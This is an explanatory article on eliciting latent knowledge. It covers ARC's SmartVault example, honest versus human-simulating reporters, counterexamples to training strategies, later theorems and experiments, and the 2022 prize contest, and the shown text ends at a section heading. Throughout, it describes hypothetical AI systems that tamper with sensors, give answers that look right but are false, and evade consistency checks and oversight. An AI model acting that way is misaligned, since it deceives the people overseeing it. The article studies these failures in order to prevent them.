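# Whether eliciting latent knowledge is solvable: how assessments changed from 2021 to 2025

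## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what would count as solving it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report the facts it has worked out internally, including facts that people cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

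Developers commonly train a model to answer questions by rewarding the answers that people judge correct. This works as long as people can tell which answers are correct. But a model that predicts the world better than its developers do will sometimes detect something they would miss, and in those cases the training can reward wrong answers that look right to people.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. No person can operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robber, so the developers build an AI to operate them. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast videos by how good the outcome looks, and the developers train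 a model to imitate the ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and runs the one whose forecast this model rates highest.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage alone. One sequence traps the robber. Another lets the robber take the diamond but leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage looks equally good in each case, so people rate the sequences equally well. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone, because the search selects sequences by how the footage will look, and tampering is one way to make it look good.

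Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, but they refuse to rely on this because it may stop working once the AI's plans are sophisticated enough. A person who goes into the vault to look is only one more sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander treats it as a rule of the example that people can never be fully sure nobody has hacked their sources of information, so the only solution is to get the truth from the AI.

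There is reason to think the predictor contains information about what really happened. After the tampering, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room, so a predictor that still forecasts it correctly must somehow have taken the tampering into account. If people could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

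So that people can ask such questions, ARC adds a reporter, a second output branch (or "head") that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The reporter is difficult to train because people can supply correct answers only for easy cases, such as recordings in which a weak AI runs the vault and every attempt at tampering is obvious. The hard cases are the ones that fool people. The natural plan is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.

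ARC examines that hope by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Given some observations, one can calculate the probability of each value of the unobserved variables. The predictor's net and the human net may describe the world with very different variables, and two quite different reporters could connect the two nets.

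The developers want a reporter called the direct translator, which converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match.

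The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It calculates what a person would believe after seeing them, fills in the human variables with those beliefs, and answers accordingly. The direct translator instead fills in the variables with what the person should believe.

| What happens in the vault | What a person makes of the footage | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Can it be in the training data? |
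|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | The diamond is gone | No | No | Yes |
| The robber takes it after clumsy tampering | The camera is lying and the diamond is gone | No | No | Yes |
| The robber takes it after undetectable tampering | The diamond is safe | No | Yes | No, because nobody watching can give the right label |

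The two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can label correctly. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, so the data don't favour either one. Holden Karnofsky, who had reviewed a draft of ARC's report, pointed out in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that experiments may fail to reveal which behaviour a system has learned, because the two coincide in any test that people fully understand. When labels contain mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better than the direct translator would. ARC mostly leaves such errors aside, partly because getting the direct translator already looks hard without them.

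If training produces the human simulator, the search can again favour tampering that is good enough to fool a person.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC studies the problem on paper, as a game between two roles that one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says how the desired reporter would behave in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that the strategy would find the desired reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

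The SmartVault example so far is one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy questions, the test case was a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets, and the breaker won by pointing to the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails on a predictor that is simply a Bayes net. No large neural network is that simple, so one may reasonably object that such a failure is weak evidence about real systems. They reply that the breaker doesn't have to describe a likely world. Such a predictor is logically consistent and physically possible, and the strategy has to work however training turns out. They also argue that it would be odd for a strategy to depend on the predictor being complicated, although they grant that messiness could change when a strategy starts to fail. As a caricature, a method that fails on a pure Bayes net with a billion parameters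 might work on a messier system with up to a trillion.

The breaker's story still has to be possible, so the breaker can lose. In *My research methodology*, an essay that describes essentially the same game, Christiano gives a failure story in which an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. He repaired it by supposing a model that works at a coarser level than atoms but is still alien to people, and judged that this version could happen.

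The breaker must also show that the answer was a failure of honesty and not just an error. ARC asks for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about "diamond" and "still in the room" in more or less any hypothetical case.
- The answer is plainly wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it makes "the diamond is in the room" false. A thief who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years makes a borderline case, which the breaker should avoid.
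- The model knows better. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not occur.

The problem depends heavily on what it means for a model to "know" something, but ARC has no formal definition. Its informal test is whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and whether the model achieves a lower loss because of this. In the SmartVault, the forecast is accurate because something inside the predictor varies with whether anyone has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues admit that the final decision rests on human judgement, and they do not expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem. The informal test seems good enough for refuting strategies, since every counterexample they use is clear-cut. Certifying that a strategy works would depend much more on exactly what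 "know" means.

### The standard for a solution

A worst-case solution to ELK is a training strategy that yields an honest reporter no matter how training shapes the predictor. ARC also limits how much extra computation the strategy can use and how much it can reduce performance, because developers would otherwise have a strong incentive to build systems that aren't honest. If M is the ordinary model and L(M) is its loss on the task its developers care about, a solution supplies a modified model M⁺ that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. M⁺ must run in a similar time to M, and L(M⁺) must be close to L(M) when nobody asks it anything. When asked a question, M⁺ must not give an answer A if it unambiguously knows that another answer A′ is better.

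The standard covers only some questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants only what it calls narrow elicitation, which means honest answers to questions that already make sense to people and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, an AI might represent the world as fundamental fields, and someone might ask it whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. If a stranger has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, then "yes, nothing has happened to it" is wrong, however foreign the concept of a chair is to the AI's own model. But the reporter need not settle whether a chair rebuilt piece by piece counts as the same one. In the discussion beneath *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the problem, Cotra added that the reporter must still say the diamond is gone even if the robber used technology that no person could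 understand, as long as people can understand the outcome.

ARC requires a solution to work in the worst case because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to find another. Working on paper is also fast, since ARC can discard a strategy as soon as it finds one plausible way the strategy could fail.

### Three claims about solvability

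People who call ELK unsolved may mean that no known strategy works, that no strategy can work, or that no available strategy will be good enough for the systems people actually build. In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, made only the first claim. ARC could describe a way for every strategy it had thought of to fail, but it said it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies, and it left open whether such failures would happen in practice.

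The evidence that no known strategy works is a set of counterexamples, one for each strategy or family of strategies. A long list of them should lower one's hopes somewhat, depending on how widely the builders have searched, but one surviving strategy would overturn the claim. New candidates still appear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on text that separates "someone claimed x" from x itself, so that it estimates whether x is true instead of imitating what people say about x. This directly addresses the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. But the paper gives only requirements for the step that converts raw text into this form, not a finished algorithm, and it relies on the broader pattern of evidence to fix the meaning of an unobserved statement. A breaker would start by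 asking what makes "the diamond is in the vault" refer to the diamond and not to what a well-informed observer would conclude.

Showing that no strategy can work requires an argument that covers even the strategies nobody has thought of yet. The argument could be a proof, or a simple test case in which dishonesty seems inevitable whatever the developers do. Christiano counts such a case as a second way for his research to succeed. ARC had none in 2021, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

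The nearest thing to a proof so far is a theorem from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the AI's surroundings as a causal diagram of variables, some of which the developers cannot observe. An honest answer about a variable Y is the value that is most probable according to the AI's own model of the world, given what it observes:

Pr_AI(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_AI(Y = y′ | observations), for every alternative value y′.

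The rival agent, a version of the human simulator, answers with whatever the evaluator finds most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that performs optimally is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it, a strategy that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may still produce the simulator.

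The result is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem shows that, with perfect feedback, such a strategy cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not estimate how often honesty would fail. It covers only strategies that have no preference among equally capable agents, so it does not apply to a method that inspects the model's internal computation and penalises one kind of reporter. ARC suspected in 2022 that better data would not be enough and that a solution would have to "open up the black box", and the theorem makes that suspicion precise for one large family of strategies. The theorem is also stronger than it needs to be in one respect. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers share the same set of variables, so the problem persists even without any mismatch between human and machine concepts.

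Hypothetical counterexamples cannot show whether a strategy works well enough in practice. That takes experiments on real models, though even a successful experiment cannot show that the strategy works in the worst case. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies language models that withhold or deny facts they have learned. Simple changes to the prompt helped a great deal. Adding a few worked examples raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from about 15 to 77, and a technique based on next-token prediction raised it to 83.

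In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) worked on something closer to ARC's problem, getting good behaviour out of flawed feedback. They trained a small model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt included a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which the model had never seen in training. On average, the model endorsed about 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% after the same training without labels. The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs, but kept the habit of agreeing in the other three.

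Results like these make it more plausible that ordinary methods can draw out knowledge a model would otherwise withhold. But the researchers could score the models only because they already had the answers. In the last row of the SmartVault table, nobody outside the machine has the answer, and a human simulator would pass every test people could set.

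## Why did every strategy in the 2021 report fail in the worst case?

The human simulator passes people's tests because it agrees with the direct translator on every case people can label. Developers must therefore either look for training cases on which the two reporters disagree or make training prefer the direct translator even where they agree. Christiano and colleagues tried better data first and then penalties on the reporter, but for every strategy they described a possible world in which training yields a dishonest reporter.

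These counterexamples differ a lot in strength. A strong one describes a bad reporter and gives a good reason to think training would select it, while a weak one shows only that nobody has ruled such a reporter out. The breaker can win with either, but a weak counterexample leaves the builder room to repair the strategy.

### Better training data

The human simulator is a counterexample to the first strategy, training on easy questions. To penalize the simulator during training, the developers need cases that would fool an observer but whose true answer somebody knows.

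The next strategy gets its labels from the person who does the tampering, since that person knows about it. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets some training questions wrong, while the direct translator gets them right whenever the predictor has detected the attack.

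The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator. The operator's trick uses only ideas people have, so an observer who checked all hundred vulnerabilities would have found it. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to approximate it as well as it can. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have detected the exploit, and a reporter that reasons roughly as well within human concepts can detect it too. If the predictor misses the exploit, the direct translator is wrong as well. Either way, the operator's labels no longer favour the direct translator.

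The two reporters give different answers later, when the AI exploits something people have no concept of. It might use a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report this tampering, but the thorough simulator would not.

If the problem is that people don't understand enough, AI could help them understand more. Researchers have proposed several ways to train AI assistants to do this. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and in iterated amplification, people and AI systems break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check. With such help, an operator could devise and label attacks that no unaided person would think of. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do science as well as they can, then look for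 a way the strategy could still fail.

The 2021 report argues that improving human understanding can fail as a strategy because it may take more computation than training the AI. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments that each lower the loss, and nobody has to understand the result, whereas science changes human understanding in steps that people can follow. The two may therefore need different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Since a solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the ordinary AI, developers may reach that limit while people still lack some of what the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then simulates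 the best-informed people that developers can produce within the limit.

This argument about resources is plausible but has not been demonstrated. A builder could refute it by showing that groups of people with AI assistants can learn anything gradient descent can, using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues did not see how to show this.

Imitative generalization, the last of the data strategies, uses gradient descent to improve the human model, so that human science doesn't have to keep up with gradient descent. It searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. People then adopt the improved net, use it to operate the vault, and label what happens.

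The hope is that the search will add facts about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the net that predicts best contains neither concept. Or the word "diamond" might remain but refer to something else, which could be worse because people might not notice. Anyone who adopted such a net could predict the footage very well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the vault.

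In the previous rounds, the bad reporter improved along with the people who supplied the labels. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues explains this pattern, because better labels leave fewer situations where the evaluator would be wrong but don't necessarily remove them all. So the case against relying on data alone is strong, even if one doubts the details of a particular round.

### Ontology identification

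In this field, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor simply does inference in a probabilistic model, and the difficulty is finding how that model corresponds to the human one. When the Alignment Research Center announced the report, it named learning this correspondence as the core difficulty.

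In the standard example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts, people think in terms of solid objects while an AI might think in terms of atoms. An AI's concepts can also be higher-level than ours, as when it predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and may have no short explanation.

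An earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, supplies notation that makes the problem more exact. Let s be a possible history of the world as people describe it, and let O(s) be what they would observe in that history. An idealised person who observes ω answers a question q with

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The person works out how probable each history is, given the observations, and uses those probabilities to answer the question. The human simulator does the same calculation, with the predicted footage as the observations ω. The direct translator also uses the function Answer, but it gets its probabilities from T(z), a translation of the predictor's internal state z into human terms, so it outputs Answer(q, T(z)). Ontology identification is the task of finding the translation T.

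People might be able to find T even if they could not have discovered the predictor's model themselves, because they would have the model in front of them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of a simulated universe from the aliens who run it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the code by doing science, but only a few years to find themselves in it once they could watch it run. The right correspondence might "click into place". But the builder can't just hope that people would recognise it, and has to explain how they would do so for any model the breaker might propose.

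Researchers had worked on this problem before ARC. The first write-up that Christiano and colleagues know of, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), concerns an agent whose goals refer to an old model of the world, O₀, after the agent has moved to a new model, O₁. The paper looks for a function φ that translates each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over states of O₀, so that the agent can still apply its old goals. To test a candidate φ, one translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. The best φ brings this result closest to the new model's own prediction.

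Christiano and colleagues found that this method also fails when there is tampering. Suppose the vault is in state X, in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows state Y, in which the diamond is safe. A translation that maps X to Y scores best, ahead of the correct translation, "the diamond is gone and the footage looks like Y", because it perfectly reproduces how a person would expect things to develop.

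Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a translation is certain to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree about the probabilities of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers on their own. The condition is necessary because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's would have to be recoverable from it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition, since one could work it out from any large enough portion of the gas.

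The theorem gives some reason to expect that ordinary concepts will translate, because many of them leave traces in many places. It gives less reason to expect this for the diamond in the vault, because after undetectable tampering the footage does not determine whether the diamond is there. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that tolerates small errors, but it limits only the average error over all situations, so a translation could be very accurate on average and still be wrong in the rare cases of tampering. Even if a translation exists, training may not find it.

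Another approach is to look inside the predictor instead of training a reporter. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts represent. If a single neuron tracked the presence of the diamond, they could read the answer from it. The task is harder when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, because researchers can easily "find" a structure that exists only in their interpretation. They would need rules for choosing between interpretations, and Christiano and colleagues think that a full statement of those rules would amount to a plausible solution to ELK. They see interpretability and training a reporter as closely related approaches to the same problem.

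The 2021 report called its estimate of this problem's share of ELK very uncertain, and said it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The other large part is learned optimisation, in which the predictor runs its own learning or planning process internally. That process may have knowledge of its own, so the developers would have to solve ELK again inside the model. The report set this aside until the simpler case was clearer.

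### Penalties on the reporter

If data can't separate the two reporters, training needs some other ground for preferring the direct translator. The usual tool is a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how the model works and not only on its answers. Training then minimises

total loss = answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. When the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters tie on answering loss and the penalty decides between them. Christiano and colleagues examined five penalties, and ARC's *ELK prize results* describe more from a contest held in 2022.

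**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a model of how people see the world and a way to do inference in it. The direct translator only needs to map each human concept to where it appears in the predictor. Intuitively, that should take fewer parameters, especially if the reporter answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are.

The breaker makes the predictor larger. The simulator stays the same size because its size depends on the human model, but the translator has to connect the human model to a predictor that resembles it less and less. A concept such as "person" is harder to define in terms of molecules than solid bodies, and harder still in terms of atoms or fields.

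ARC made this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain what they see in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. To find an object in the predictor's model, the direct translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its size grows more slowly. If the objects consist of enough cells, the simulator is the simpler reporter.

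This is a strong counterexample because every step is explicit. Christiano and colleagues admit that one could not keep adding layers of physics forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they thought translation might already be quite complex for the networks of 2021. A real simulator might also need fewer parameters than assumed here, because it could reuse the model of people that a good predictor already contains.

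**Penalizing computation time** should help the direct translator, at least while the predictor is small, because the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. The human simulator must do inference across the human model to answer even one question.

An example with invented numbers shows where this stops working. Suppose the human simulator needs a billion (10⁹) steps per question, whatever the size of the predictor. Suppose also that human concepts are spread so widely through the predictor that the direct translator must look at one node in every thousand, taking one step per node.

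| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator's steps | Human simulator's steps | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | Direct translator |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Human simulator |

The penalty produces an honest reporter only in systems with fewer than a trillion (10¹²) nodes. Tests on systems below that size would not reveal that a larger one will behave differently.

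But the assumption that the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation is doubtful. Working out what happened from some footage can be extremely hard, and the simulator has to start from scratch, while the direct translator reuses the predictor's work. If the training questions became harder as the predictor grew, the simulator would need more computation too. For example, if it needed one step for every hundred nodes in the predictor, the direct translator would need a tenth as much computation at every size, and the preference would never flip to the simulator.

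So the breaker has to claim that the training questions stay fairly easy, which may be true. Some inference problems are practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the predictor can't solve those either, so they don't help the direct translator. The builder needs questions that are hard for the simulator but easy given the predictor's conclusions. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset of such questions, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

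Others were less hopeful. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the direct translator has to beat every other possible reporter, not just the human simulator, on how much loss or computation it saves for the complexity it adds. If the penalty on time is too strong, training produces a table of memorised answers. The builder must therefore balance speed against simplicity, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that without very careful adjustment, training could still favour the human simulator.

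**Reliance on late-computed variables.** The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. The human simulator needs the finished footage, but the direct translator can often stop earlier. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen, which later tears. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator must wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because that determines what a person watching the footage would believe.

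The developers can use this by letting the reporter select which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalizing it for all the computation that produced them. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the earliest values and redo the predictor's work without a penalty.

The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera, so well that nobody will ever find out, and who will take the diamond only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. Just after the tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that no person will believe the diamond is gone. Because the penalty rewards early answers, a reporter can save computation by saying "the diamond is there" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or people will think it is. If this shortcut helps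 in training, the reporter may learn it, and it gives the wrong answer about this robber.

The story shows that the truth may not always be available before the appearance, though it does not show that such a shortcut would be useful in any real training set.

**Working with many predictors.** The developers could penalise a reporter for working with many predictors, because a direct translator depends on how one particular predictor is arranged. It might decide whether the diamond is there by testing whether nodes 38 and 187 have equal values, which would be meaningless for a predictor with a different arrangement. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

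Nobody can count predictors directly, so ARC proposed to search for a simpler substitute that still gets plausible answers out of the reporter. If the search succeeds easily, the reporter is not specific to its predictor. In simplified form,

penalty = size of the reporter + size of the predictor − size of the simplest substitute.

The human simulator gets a large penalty because its substitute can be very simple. The direct translator's penalty is smaller, since any substitute for it must share much of the real predictor's structure. In effect, this offsets some of the complexity that the translator's parameters add, because those parameters also describe the predictor.

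A bad reporter can defeat this strategy by memorising a description of the right predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor it is given against that description. If the part matches, the reporter simulates a human, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. The reporter therefore works with only one predictor, and the check takes very little computation.

Storing the description takes parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. A model can be both simple and enormous, as in the Game of Life, where the same three rules apply to every cell. This counterexample is weakest on the starting state, because a good predictor of the real world must also know what the world is like at the outset, including what people are like, and that takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this weakness would save the strategy, but did not consider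 the question completely settled.

The human simulator gives answers that would convince a person about each case separately. People might catch it by looking for inconsistencies between its answers across many cases.

Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses a certain location in the computer's memory, which seems normal to people. The predictor has learned that this tends to corrupt the camera, and it assigns a 49% chance to successful tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know about the memory effect would give successful tampering and the vault stopping the robber a 1% chance each.

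The human simulator learns from the predictor that the diamond looks safe half the time, then explains this as a person would. The person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage, whereas they would coincide in about 6% of cases if they were unrelated. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about as often as expected by chance. Training could therefore penalise the suspicious negative correlation in the simulator's answers.

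The breaker's reporter starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it as a simulator, and changes some answers to cancel them. To do this, it must know where people are mistaken about the world, which seems to require running the huge predictor on many inputs. But a model only slightly better than the human one could reveal enough of these mistakes. If the human model has N nodes, this intermediate model might have 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, so the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use much less computation than direct translation.

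Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight". They sketched the cheating reporter but gave no working algorithm, and they thought some consistency check might well give the direct translator a large advantage. Complexity theory offers a reason for hope. A weak questioner can check many more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the other has been asked. A dishonest reporter is in a similar position if the developers compare its answers on randomly chosen inputs. It must keep its answers consistent across a vast number of possible comparisons, and telling the truth might be the way to do that with the least computation.

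### The ideas left standing

The breaker's arguments are strongest against better data and a plain complexity penalty, and weakest against time penalties and consistency checks. By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that ELK involved any fundamental difficulty, rather than just a series of technical difficulties with particular approaches. They thought nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty. So the report supports the claim that no known strategy works, but offers little evidence that ELK is unsolvable.

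For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggested combining their strategies. Developers would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if even one reporter reported tampering. They reasoned that a reporter which does well in training and fails later has probably failed by imitating people, so a single report of tampering should be believed even if the other reporters disagree. This stops working if developers train reporters to give alarming answers or to disagree for its own sake. They thought these methods might be enough for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that contain learned optimisation.

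The report also described three more ambitious ideas, which were too vague for clear counterexamples. One was to improve the penalties until even a bad reporter had to use direct translation somewhere in its computation, and then to extract that part with imitative generalization. The report put the chance that this is possible below 50%. Another was to make the translator smaller by specifying only a few facts about each concept. For example, one could specify that a diamond is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, then search the predictor for whatever fits those facts. But the human simulator's concept of a diamond fits them too, and it is unclear whether any simple specification would exclude it.

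ARC was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both the direct translator and the human simulator will give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers might be consistent because one neuron in the predictor represents "diamond in the room at minute ten", another represents the same fact at minute eleven, and a strong connection links them. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for stories that a person would find sensible. If training could distinguish these explanations, it might be able to reject the simulator even when the two reporters give the same answers.

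Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to use such reasons. Training could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simpler explanation, or one that lies in the predictor and not in the reporter. It could also treat consistency as evidence for the hypothesis H that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and that the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. If a given reason is much more likely under H than for a random reporter, by enough to outweigh H's low prior probability, the reporter is probably honest. A reporter that searches for consistent stories would be consistent whether or not H is true, so its consistency would count for little.

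A bad reporter might find this hard to evade, because any method it used to appear consistent would be part of the explanation. But the proposal depended on the notion of a reason for consistency, which ARC could not yet define. Christiano and colleagues tentatively described a reason as a way to verify that a model is probably consistent, ideally much faster than by running it on many inputs. They had no good account of how to find one in a trained network, and ARC spent much of the following years trying to supply it.

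## Did the 197 proposals of the 2022 prize contest get any further?

Some other researchers responded to the 2021 report with ideas for exposing the tampering itself without changing the reporter, using extra sensors or experiments designed by a second AI. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replied to ideas of this kind from David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. ARC claimed only that each idea could fail, and did not estimate how likely the failures were.

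### Extra sensors and better experiments

The simplest of these ideas is to leave some sensors out of the predictor's training. Developers install more cameras, microphones or seismographs and show their readings only to the people who label the training questions. Those people should then notice some tampering that the main camera misses. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts every sensor's readings and reports what a person would infer from all of them. This need not take much extra computation. The AI may notice the extra sensors or guess where the developers put them, and when unsure whether a sensor exists, it can predict a reading anyway.

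Developers could also vary the sensors at random and train a model, Predict+, to forecast a sensor's reading from its description. People could then request forecasts for many sensors that nobody has built. But every training example comes from a real sensor. Given a description of a hypothetical one, a well-informed model might treat it as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset and forecast whatever usually follows from that. Even a sensible forecast might not help. If the AI searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, it would have tampered with the hypothetical sensor too, so the misleading reading is arguably the correct forecast.

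Experiments have similar problems. A second AI might walk people through building an X-ray machine to show that the vault is empty, but this fails if the first AI controls the instruments. The second AI could also tamper with the sensors itself and make a safe vault look compromised. One fix assumes that revealing earlier tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an AI that needs N steps to undo 10N + 100 steps of tampering. After 200 steps of tampering, it can reveal the problem in 10. After 2,100 steps, it needs 200, while faking a problem from scratch takes little more than 100. A vault tampered with this heavily would therefore look safer than an untouched one.

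The remaining idea is to compare a plan with similar plans. If a slight change to a plan makes the camera show something physically impossible, people can tell that the original plan interferes with the camera, even if they don't understand how. In the breaker's counterexample, the AI first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a hash, a short code that depends on every action. Any change to the plan then stops the AI before it can reveal the tampering. The device is far-fetched, but a plan could be just as sensitive to changes for ordinary reasons, such as late actions that work only after very specific preparation.

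These replies vary in strength. Training could quite naturally produce a simulator that forecasts a few more readings, but the rule of 10N + 100 steps is simply stipulated.

### What a prize meant

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this exchange into a public contest, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled all the counterexamples it had described so far. Entrants did not have to solve ELK. A proposal earned $5,000 if the breaker had to add something new to the test case to defeat it. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

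The announcement listed nine features of a hard case, and a proposal had to work even if all nine held at once. Most came from the 2021 report, including a human simulator far smaller and faster than the direct translator. Others came from the exchange about sensors, including tampering that no later action can reveal. Entrants could also argue that some features were impossible or contradicted each other. ARC warned them to expect a breaker who assumes that "you get what you train for", meaning the model learns whatever behaviour minimises the proposed loss, whether or not it is honest.

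The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that arrived before mid-January, which earned $70,000 between them. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. His post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* had explained that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, which helps explain why ARC paid for good ideas it already knew. The 32 prizes therefore went to proposals that forced the breaker to make a new move, and none of these proposals was a solution.

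### Reporters that are useful to another AI

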